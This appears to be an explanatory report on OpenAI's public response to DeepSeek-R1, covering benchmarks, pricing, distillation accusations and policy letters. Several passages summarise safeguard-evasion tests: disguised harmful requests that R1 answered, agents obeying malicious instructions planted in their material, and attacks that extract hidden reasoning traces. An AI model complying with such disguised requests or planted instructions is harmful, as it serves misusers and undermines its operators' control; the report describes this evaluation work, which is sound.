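# OpenAI's public response to DeepSeek-R1

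## What DeepSeek-R1 was, and what Altman said about it in January 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download it, and on tests of mathematics, science and programming it came close to o1, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at a small fraction of the price. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 and expressed regret that OpenAI kept its models closed. The company also responded by accusing DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, telling the White House that DeepSeek was under state control, and releasing downloadable models of its own in August 2025.

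### The model

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, started it in July 2023, and High-Flyer owns and funds it.

R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in many written steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first models of this kind in September 2024 but showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, while DeepSeek showed R1's in full.

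DeepSeek also published the training method, in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model with 671 billion parameters. The model produced 16 answers to each practice question, and a program checked whether each answer's final number was correct or its code passed the tests. Training then pushed the model towards the answers that scored above their group's average. The size of the push was the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and only correctness counts, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. An experimental version trained this way, with no human-written reasoning to copy, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with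 Chinese, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, a reward for sticking to one language, and further training on general tasks.

R1's scores sit beside o1's as follows.

| Benchmark | R1 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |

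DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it took the o1 figures from OpenAI's publications. The two columns therefore don't come from one controlled test, but Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, also judged R1 to be on par with o1 on benchmarks. Epoch's broader index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives R1 about 139 points, compared with about 143 for o1 and about 137 for o1-mini, a smaller model from September 2024. On that scale, it is fairer to call R1 close to o1 than equal to it, though the scores come from two editions of the index that differ slightly.

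R1 differed from o1 in how it was released. OpenAI sold o1 through ChatGPT and an API, which is paid access to a model that runs on its maker's servers. The maker can see what customers send, change the price, block users or withdraw the model. DeepSeek offered an API too, but it also released R1 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's trained parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them. DeepSeek cannot take those copies back or control how people use them, and Guo and colleagues acknowledged that further training by others could undo the model's safety protections.

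In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) put R1 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use with almost no conditions, and invited people to train other models on R1's outputs. It also released six smaller models trained this way, which matters because the full R1 is far too large to run on an ordinary computer. DeepSeek called the release "fully open-source", though strictly that would also require the training data and code, which it kept private. Altman and much of the press used the phrase in the same loose way.

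R1 was also much cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. A customer who sent R1 a million tokens and got a million back paid $0.55 plus $2.19, or $2.74. The same usage on o1 cost $15 plus $60, or $75, at OpenAI's list price, about 27 times as much. That ratio is a rough guide to what a user would have saved, because two models can use very different numbers of tokens on the same problem. List prices also don't show what a model costs to run.

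Investors took a week to react. Over the weekend of 25 January, DeepSeek's free app overtook ChatGPT to top Apple's download chart, and reports spread that DeepSeek had spent only $5.6 million on training, a figure that leaves out most of the cost of developing a model. On Monday 27 January, shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 17%. Silicon UK, in *OpenAI's Altman Promises 'Much Better' Models After DeepSeek Reveal*, put the loss at $600 billion, and according to VentureBeat, no American company had ever lost so much in a day. Investors feared that if good models were this cheap, the industry had ordered far too many chips.

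### Altman's posts on X

Altman replied that evening in posts that The Hill quoted almost in full in *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. (Some outlets date the posts 28 January because of time zones.) He called R1 "an impressive model", particularly for what DeepSeek could deliver at the price. The qualification leaves open whether R1 was impressive regardless of price. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, was blunter on a call with reporters, calling R1 a good model, "on par with where we were a number of months ago".

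Epoch's index supports Weil's description. R1 falls between OpenAI's small reasoning model of September 2024 and the full o1 of December. OpenAI was also further ahead than its products showed. It had presented results from o3, o1's successor, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 appeared. When Altman wrote that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models", one of those models already existed.

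Altman added that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor", but within days OpenAI was suggesting that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

Altman also wrote, "We will pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would bring them forward. Three launches followed within ten days.

The first was o3-mini, a small, cheap reasoning model released on 31 January. OpenAI had said in December that it planned to release the model around the end of January, and on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman had written that it would ship in about two weeks. It arrived on schedule, so DeepSeek can't have moved the date by much.

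The 27-fold price gap was between R1 and o1, an expensive model that OpenAI was about to undercut with o3-mini. Eleven days after R1's release, o3-mini was the nearest OpenAI model, and it cost $5.50 for a million tokens in and a million out, twice R1's price. Epoch AI gives o3-mini 141 points and R1 139. A twofold gap is still large, but it is much less alarming than the figure that circulated while Nvidia's shares were falling.

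The second launch, on 2 February, was deep research, an agent that browses the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. It ran on a version of o3, so the underlying model predated R1. OpenAI had given no public date for the product, so outsiders cannot tell whether it moved the launch. If Altman did pull a release forward, this is the most likely of the three.

R1's influence is clearest in the smallest change OpenAI made, which was to start showing ChatGPT users, on 6 February, a longer and more detailed account of o3-mini's chain of thought. Altman had promised this a week earlier and had credited R1 with changing OpenAI's mind. OpenAI still edited the raw text, and Weil had explained that it was reluctant to show everything because competitors could train on it.

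Altman's last claim that evening was that "more compute is more important now than ever before" to OpenAI's mission, and that the world would want to use a great deal of AI. He had an obvious interest in saying so, because six days earlier OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a data-centre project with a stated commitment of up to $500 billion, and investors were now asking whether such spending made sense. Altman was disputing how investors had interpreted R1, and R1's training offers him some support. As the experimental version improved, its answers grew to include hundreds and then thousands of tokens of reasoning per question, and each token takes computing power to produce. A model like R1 may be cheap to train and still raise the total demand for chips, if enough people use it for problems that need long reasoning.

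### The Reddit session of 31 January

On the afternoon of Friday 31 January, the day o3-mini came out, Altman, Weil and four colleagues held an hour-long "Ask Me Anything" (AMA) session on Reddit. The notice on OpenAI's developer forum, *Reddit AMA with OpenAI's Sam Altman, Mark Chen, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan*, described it as a talk about o3-mini and the future of AI. The session drew about 2,000 comments, and two of Altman's replies made news.

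Vice reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They've 'Been on the Wrong Side'* that one user asked, "Would you consider releasing some model weights, and publishing some research?" Willison (2025), a programmer who keeps a public log of AI news, quoted Altman's reply. Altman confirmed that OpenAI was discussing it and wrote, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He said OpenAI needed to work out a different open source strategy, but added that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and that it was "also not our current highest priority".

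Altman presented the famous phrase as his personal opinion, and said that some of his colleagues disagreed and that OpenAI had more pressing things to do. He didn't promise a model or give a date. He also didn't mention DeepSeek in this answer, although the timing suggests he very likely had R1 in mind.

Weil was more specific and more modest. According to McKay's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*, he said that OpenAI was considering releasing older models that were no longer state of the art, but that it had not made a final decision. A reader who believed both men would have expected, at most, an old model at some unspecified time. OpenAI's open-weight release that August was more ambitious.

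Press coverage gave little weight to Altman's qualifications. Fortune ran a story from the news agency AFP under the headline *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025). The headline dropped "I personally think" and changed "have been" to "is", and its full version added "after DeepSeek shock", a cause that Altman hadn't given. AFP's first sentence widened the subject from model weights to openness about "how its technology works". VentureBeat's opening described a "striking admission" and a "potential seismic shift in strategy". McKay's list of takeaways also left out the word "personally". AFP and VentureBeat did report the disagreement and the low priority further down, so a careful reader could work out what Altman had written, but the version that spread was a shorter one that presented his answer as a confession by OpenAI.

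The headlines had some basis. Altman ran OpenAI, was speaking at an event it had organised, and said "we". A chief executive's opinion of his own firm's strategy also carries more weight than an ordinary employee's. But he had just told the public that his colleagues were divided, so his remark was not an admission by the company.

The other reply was directly about DeepSeek. A user called R1 very impressive, said it had probably been trained on other models' output, and asked how it changed OpenAI's plans. Altman replied, "It's a very good model!" but did not address the remark about training. He wrote that OpenAI would produce better models, "but we will maintain less of a lead than we did in ...". That sentence is the most informative thing he said that week, because it went against his company's interest and could turn out to be false.

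### How the two predictions have fared

Altman's prediction of better models came true quickly. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 147 on Epoch's index, compared with 143 for o1. GPT-5 followed in August with a score of 150, and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with 158.

Whether the lead shrank depends on whose lead Altman meant. He said "we", which most naturally means OpenAI against everybody, and on that reading he was right that the lead would shrink, and perhaps too optimistic. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, another American company, had overtaken OpenAI's best released model on Epoch's index, with 154 points to 150.

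The comparison with China is less clear. Epoch found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was probably widest after GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and took Chinese companies a long time to match. R1 came out a little over four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, so the lead had already narrowed since 2023 by the time Altman made his prediction.

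The gap doesn't seem to have narrowed much since. On 1 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, published its assessment of DeepSeek's next major model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields and used a statistical model to estimate each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 for ability and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference that gives GPT-5.5 more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

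By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old, while CAISI found it eight months behind. The estimates differ mainly because they rest on different tests. On GPQA Diamond, the public science exam in the table above, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a software engineering test that CAISI built and never published, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in American models being ahead, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly.

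Epoch's estimate is lower. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, with the best closed ones since January 2026. Its four-month estimate is slightly higher than the three months Epoch found in October 2025. But the average gap of 8 points on the index suggests a longer lag. The frontier has been gaining about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points takes nearly seven months. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Measuring the lag in months is imprecise, and any estimate between four and eight is defensible for the first half of 2026.

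The gap between open and closed models is narrowing in one field, cyberattacks. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests what models can do in cyberattacks, found that the best open models of 2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The open models were somewhat further behind on longer simulated attacks.

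In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in a public comparison of front-end coding, meaning the parts of a website that users see. Axios ran the story as *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later the British and American institutes published a joint test of the model's hacking ability. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The test used a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and NIST attached a wide margin of error to the result. The coding comparison was just as narrow. Barry's later estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, falls between what those two headlines suggest. Barry found that the best open model was GLM-5.3, which is also Chinese.

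DeepSeek's price advantage, which Altman had singled out for praise, has changed more than the gap in ability. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which it chose as an American model of similar ability and cost. A million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost $5.22 on V4 Pro and $5.25 on GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was still up to 53% cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared the full cost of solving the tasks, but it cost 41% more on another.

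## OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek copied its models

Altman ignored the Reddit user's remark that R1 had probably learned from other models' output, but OpenAI had been hinting at this to reporters for two days. Training one model on another's outputs to give it similar abilities is called distillation.

### How distillation works and why OpenAI forbids it

Engineers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. A developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers and trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time. If the next token in the teacher's answer is "12" and the student gives it a probability of 0.2, the usual measure of error, the negative logarithm of that probability, is about 1.6. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the error, which falls to about 0.1 when the probability reaches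 0.9. After many thousands of answers, the student has learned some of the teacher's knowledge and style, and it can also learn methods if the answers include the steps used to reach them.

Distilling a rival's model usually means using it to write training data. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) pointed out that nobody can steal a whole model this way. Toner, who runs a technology research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, explained that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of training, but the developer still has to do the rest.

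Companies routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and DeepSeek made the six small models it released alongside R1 the same way. Academics distil commercial models for research, and Toner noted that the industry largely accepts this if they aren't building a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, separates "authorized" from "adversarial" distillation. They differ in whether the teacher model's owner agreed to the training, which can otherwise be identical.

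OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models. Otherwise, a competitor could get much of the benefit of research OpenAI paid for, including the failed experiments, for the price of some API calls, and then undercut OpenAI.

Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, which is a weaker charge than theft. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that trade secret law doesn't seem to cover mass distillation, because the distiller gets the same kind of output as any legitimate user. It said the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but it saw no evidence that they had. OpenAI later accused people working for Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, of doing this.

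### The allegations of January 2025

On 28 January 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. He didn't describe the evidence. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who told Nolan that companies in China and elsewhere were "constantly trying to distill the models of leading U.S. AI companies".

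OpenAI's statement was more careful than Sacks's because it described attempts rather than successes and didn't name DeepSeek. The most direct public accusation therefore came from Sacks, a government official, who cited evidence held by OpenAI. When Nolan asked OpenAI for evidence about DeepSeek in particular, the company declined to give any.

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were investigating. According to Just Security, a journal of national security law, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. This would be a serious lead if true, but neither company published the supporting records at the time.

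"No, we have no plans to sue DeepSeek right now," Altman told reporters in Tokyo on 3 February, according to an AFP story in the South China Morning Post. He said OpenAI would keep building great products instead. Candid.Technology speculated that OpenAI held back because it faced copyright claims of its own. OpenAI may also have had practical reasons. A suit would have obliged it to produce its evidence, and as Nolan pointed out, proving what DeepSeek did would be hard without DeepSeek's internal data.

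### What the evidence shows about R1

People who say that DeepSeek copied OpenAI may mean that R1's training data contained some text from ChatGPT, that DeepSeek collected such text on purpose, or that R1's abilities depend on it. They often treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of the others.

In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek says it trained the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but admits that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". This is unsurprising, because DeepSeek assembled the 14.8 trillion tokens of training data after people had spent two years pasting ChatGPT's answers onto the internet.

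That admission makes one popular piece of evidence much weaker. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reports that when a science-fiction prompt was used to disrupt R1's account of itself, R1 replied that it was "an AI developed by OpenAI". A model might well write that if it had been secretly trained on output from OpenAI's API, or if it had merely picked up a lot of ChatGPT transcripts from the web.

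Better evidence of deliberate collection comes from DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek built on the same base. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) collected 10,000 responses from each of seven language models and trained a classifier to guess which model had written a text. Responses from DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o were hard to tell apart. The researchers took this as a hint that GPT-4o had written part of V3's fine-tuning data, the example answers that turn a base model into a chatbot. They also fine-tuned Qwen, a small Chinese model, on GPT-4o's answers, and its text became harder to distinguish from GPT-4o's. This shows that distillation can produce such a resemblance, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

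DeepSeek's denials cover less than they appear to. Nature published the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news story, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the paper's appendix, DeepSeek denied intentionally adding OpenAI's output during the last phase of the base model's training.

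Neither denial covers the answers that DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3, and DeepSeek reused the non-reasoning part of that data to train R1, according to the appendix. If GPT-4o wrote some of those answers, R1 could have learned from them how to write an essay or answer a general question, and both denials would still be true.

The claim that R1's abilities depend on OpenAI's outputs is the weakest of the three. The experimental version of R1 became good at competition mathematics with no reasoning examples to copy. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face who reviewed the Nature paper, told the journal that he couldn't be 100% sure that DeepSeek used no OpenAI examples. But other labs' attempts to replicate DeepSeek's training method suggested to him that the method was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called DeepSeek's rebuttal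 "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". DeepSeek has not released the training data, the only thing that could settle the matter.

DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the base model had seen a large amount of worked reasoning in its web data, which allowed it to produce plausible attempts for the later training to select from. Some of that reasoning may have come from ChatGPT, so nobody can rule out that R1 benefited from OpenAI's models. Still, any chatbot text that helped the base model did so before the trial-and-error training that produced most of R1's skill at mathematics. On the public evidence, DeepSeek plausibly used GPT-4o's answers deliberately somewhere in V3's fine-tuning, but R1's mathematical skill is unlikely to have depended on them.

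### Borrowing in both directions

Many people had little sympathy for OpenAI's complaint because the company had trained its own models on other people's copyrighted work. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reported that six weeks later, OpenAI was citing Chinese competition as a reason to be free of copyright restrictions. The inconsistency doesn't make the accusation false, and OpenAI can reply that DeepSeek's staff would have had to accept its terms, whereas an author whose book is in a training set made no agreement with OpenAI. But that reply helps OpenAI only in a contract dispute. Morally, the author and OpenAI have much the same grievance, since somebody used their work without permission to build a product that competes with it.

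Ideas have also moved both ways. DeepSeek's training method simplifies proximal policy optimization, an algorithm OpenAI researchers published in 2017. Sun told Nature that almost all the 2025 work on training language models by trial and error "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". Training on R1's outputs broke no terms either, since DeepSeek had invited it. OpenAI publishes little about how it trains its leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether it took anything from R1.

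Learning from a published paper is different from harvesting a competitor's outputs against its rules. But the exchange of ideas makes it hard to believe that DeepSeek's progress was simply theft, and Toner warned senators against making policy on that assumption.

### The letter of February 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek by name in a letter to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times, an internal review suggested that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had evaded OpenAI's access restrictions. OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect outputs from American models automatically, and that networks of unauthorised resellers were selling access to OpenAI's services.

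OpenAI concluded from this that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American research and was using the outputs to train R1's successor. That suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI's records can show only what the accounts requested, not what DeepSeek did with the answers, and AI companies also use rivals' models for comparison and ordinary programming. OpenAI also didn't explain how it had tied the accounts to DeepSeek. In the passage quoted in a Reuters story carried by The News, it called them "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees". OpenAI declined to comment further, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

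Most of the letter, even if accurate, concerns the model that would follow R1. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, did not distinguish between the two models when he said that Chinese companies would keep exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

OpenAI wanted the US government to treat distillation as a threat to national security as well as a breach of OpenAI's terms. Its main argument was that distillation often copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, which makes misuse in biology or chemistry easier. Distillation can have this effect, because a model trained on thousands of useful answers and no refusals will be useful and seldom refuse.

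A developer that distills another company's model can add its own safeguards. DeepSeek trained a safety system for R1 on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Open weights are a larger danger than distillation because they let others undo a model's safeguards, whether or not its developer used distillation.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, gave more detail that winter. It counted more than 16 million interactions, through over 24,000 accounts, that it judged to be distillation attempts by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The figures are Anthropic's own, but they are specific enough for Toner to call the evidence of Chinese distillation strong. Toner still thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies kept up.

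### The US government joins in

A House committee was much harsher in an April report, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The committee called the conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed" and recommended higher civil and criminal penalties.

On 23 April the White House science office issued a memorandum on "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models". According to Just Security, it committed the administration to helping American companies coordinate their defences. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun to share information about distillation, as Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reported, but competitors who cooperate risk breaking antitrust law. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by analysts at the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that the memorandum is incomplete and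 should address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips, and set out how the government would hold offenders accountable.

The most direct official claim about R1 came in September from the NSA, CISA and FBI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) stated that DeepSeek had distilled American models since at least late 2024 to train R1 and V3, and that distillation was the "critical core" of Chinese companies' AI development.

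The agencies' account fits the original R1 poorly. The agencies named 12 American models that DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, came out after R1. Three of those eight, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August or September 2025, which is late for "mid-2025". DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 that year, so the agencies may have meant the later versions.

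The list also leaves out o1, the model that R1 supposedly copied. It includes GPT-4o, and the skills the agencies listed include legal work, question answering and creative writing. This fits the suspicion about V3's fine-tuning data much better than it fits the claim that DeepSeek took its reasoning from OpenAI. The agencies may have secret intelligence, but they don't explain in their section on DeepSeek how they know any of this.

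### From DeepSeek to Moonshot

OpenAI was slower than the government to accuse Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused the company of large-scale distillation. Hours later, on 21 July, Bloomberg asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. Brockman called it "pretty good" and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (Constantin, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*, 2026). Two days later, he told reporters that the public was right to care about distillation but that the solution would ultimately be technical (Semafor, *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, 2026).

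OpenAI made its accusation on 30 September. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to make the company's models reveal their protected reasoning, the full chain of thought that it hides from customers. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was related.

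Sixteen thousand prompts is a small number compared with Anthropic's 16 million interactions. But an example with full reasoning is far more useful than an ordinary answer, and DeepSeek had needed only thousands of examples to make R1's reasoning readable. The surge came after Brockman's interview, when Kimi K3 was already out, so the data could only have helped a later model.

OpenAI published more about this campaign, including dates and counts, than it ever had about R1, but Johnson noted that it offered no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

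In October, *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* in The Information named DeepSeek and Moonshot among the Chinese developers relying on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. If the report is right, distillation continued after the July campaign was stopped.

On 20 November, OpenAI described its defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) treated the paper as a declaration of war in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), reporting that OpenAI was banning thousands of linked accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands, and that it called on Congress to legislate and tighten export controls. Congress already had a bill before it, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and on 15 November Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in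 the AI Race*.

The paper's most useful evidence comes from an experiment in which OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on a teacher model's exact reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copy trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. This result gives OpenAI a good reason to hide its models' reasoning. It also weakens the original accusation, because DeepSeek could have collected only summaries and final answers unless it had found a way in 2024 to extract o1's hidden reasoning.

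OpenAI also measured how often simulated attackers could extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI ran this test itself, and real distillers may find attacks that it didn't try.

O'Shei objected to the whole approach. Customers pay for the hidden reasoning, and it often gives the first sign that an AI agent has stopped following instructions, so hiding it can let mistakes go unnoticed for longer. R1 had pushed OpenAI to show users more of that reasoning in February 2025. Fear of distillation is now a reason to show less, which hurts many customers who aren't training models.

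## The March 2025 submission to the White House

On 13 March 2025, six weeks after Altman had welcomed DeepSeek as "a new competitor", OpenAI told the White House in a 15-page letter that DeepSeek was "state-controlled". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the letter. The Trump administration had asked for public comments by 15 March as it prepared its AI Action Plan, a national strategy for AI. Anthropic, Google and several think tanks also responded, according to Just Security.

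### Lehane's case about DeepSeek

Lehane (2025) described a race between AI led by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and "democratic AI", OpenAI's term for AI built on principles it ascribes to the United States. He wrote that R1 mattered because it showed the state of that race, not because of its capabilities, which were "at best on par with several US models". He concluded that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Altman had said much the same on Reddit, and R1's benchmark scores support this assessment.

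Lehane then compared DeepSeek with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer that Washington regards as a security threat. He argued that building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure was risky because the CCP could compel the company to manipulate them. He called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and said its users gave up their privacy and security. Chinese law requires the company to hand over user data on demand, and Lehane added that DeepSeek used the data to train better systems for the CCP. He gave no source for his claims about the subsidy, state control or training, and he didn't mention distillation.

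Lehane did link a source for his claim that DeepSeek's models are more willing to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud. Cisco, the American networking company, took 50 harmful requests from a public test set and disguised them to get past models' safeguards. R1 complied with all 50, while OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26%. But GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model, complied with 86%, and Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, with 96%. Lehane blamed R1's behaviour on the CCP, which he said treats violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw". Cisco's results don't support that explanation, because two American models complied nearly as often as R1.

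Later tests supported the claim that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. In September 2025 CAISI reported that an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the tester used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. AI agents built on the updated R1 were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* reported that Anthropic had raised similar concerns in its own submission to the White House. Its claim, which was narrower than Lehane's and easier to check, was that R1 answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious.

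### What OpenAI wanted

Lehane made five proposals, on state laws, exports, copyright, infrastructure and the government's use of AI. He named DeepSeek in the details of only the copyright proposal.

American courts had not settled whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Lehane wanted the government to support the view that it is. He argued that Chinese developers would use the data regardless, and that if American companies couldn't, "the race for AI is effectively over". He cited DeepSeek's rapid progress as proof that America could lose.

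R1 is a poor example for this argument because its skill at mathematics came mainly from trial and error, not from training on more copyrighted books. If American companies had lost in court, they would have had to license some works and drop others. That would have been expensive, but they would still have had data to train on and could have kept competing.

Lehane counted 781 state AI bills introduced that year. He proposed that companies voluntarily share information with the federal government and receive protection from state rules on the safety of advanced models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. He had a fair point that states can enforce their laws more easily against OpenAI than against DeepSeek. But no state had a law on the safety of advanced models in force when R1 came out, so state regulation can't explain why America's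 lead had narrowed. Lehane also wanted to reward participating companies with an easier path to government contracts. Fortune (2025) saw "no small degree of chutzpah" in that proposal.

Lehane based the infrastructure and government proposals on China's general strengths. He wanted tax credits, government guarantees, new transmission lines and faster permits because an authoritarian state can quickly mobilize money and energy. He also wanted federal agencies to approve AI tools faster because China was setting ambitious targets for AI in its administration and military. He wrote that security approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector. In November 2025, a letter to David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cited Lehane's letter in discussing OpenAI's requests for federal support.

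OpenAI had wanted most of these proposals before R1 existed, and R1 mainly gave it a new argument for them. OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint, a set of policy proposals for the United States, on 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released the model. The Blueprint called for national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones, and warned that investors' money would go to Chinese-backed projects if America didn't attract it. In its summary of Lehane's letter, OpenAI (2025) described the proposals as derived from the Blueprint, except on copyright, where they updated it. The copyright proposal was also the one that used DeepSeek as an argument.

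### Which ban OpenAI asked for

The words that made headlines were in the export proposal, which built on the AI diffusion rule that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) called the rule the most comprehensive American attempt yet to regulate worldwide access to computing power for AI. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes were shut out. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

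Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but admit many more countries to the top one, Tier I, if they committed to democratic AI. He also wanted to abolish the caps and make open models readily available abroad. He called open versus closed models a "false choice", an early sign of OpenAI's own open-weight release that August.

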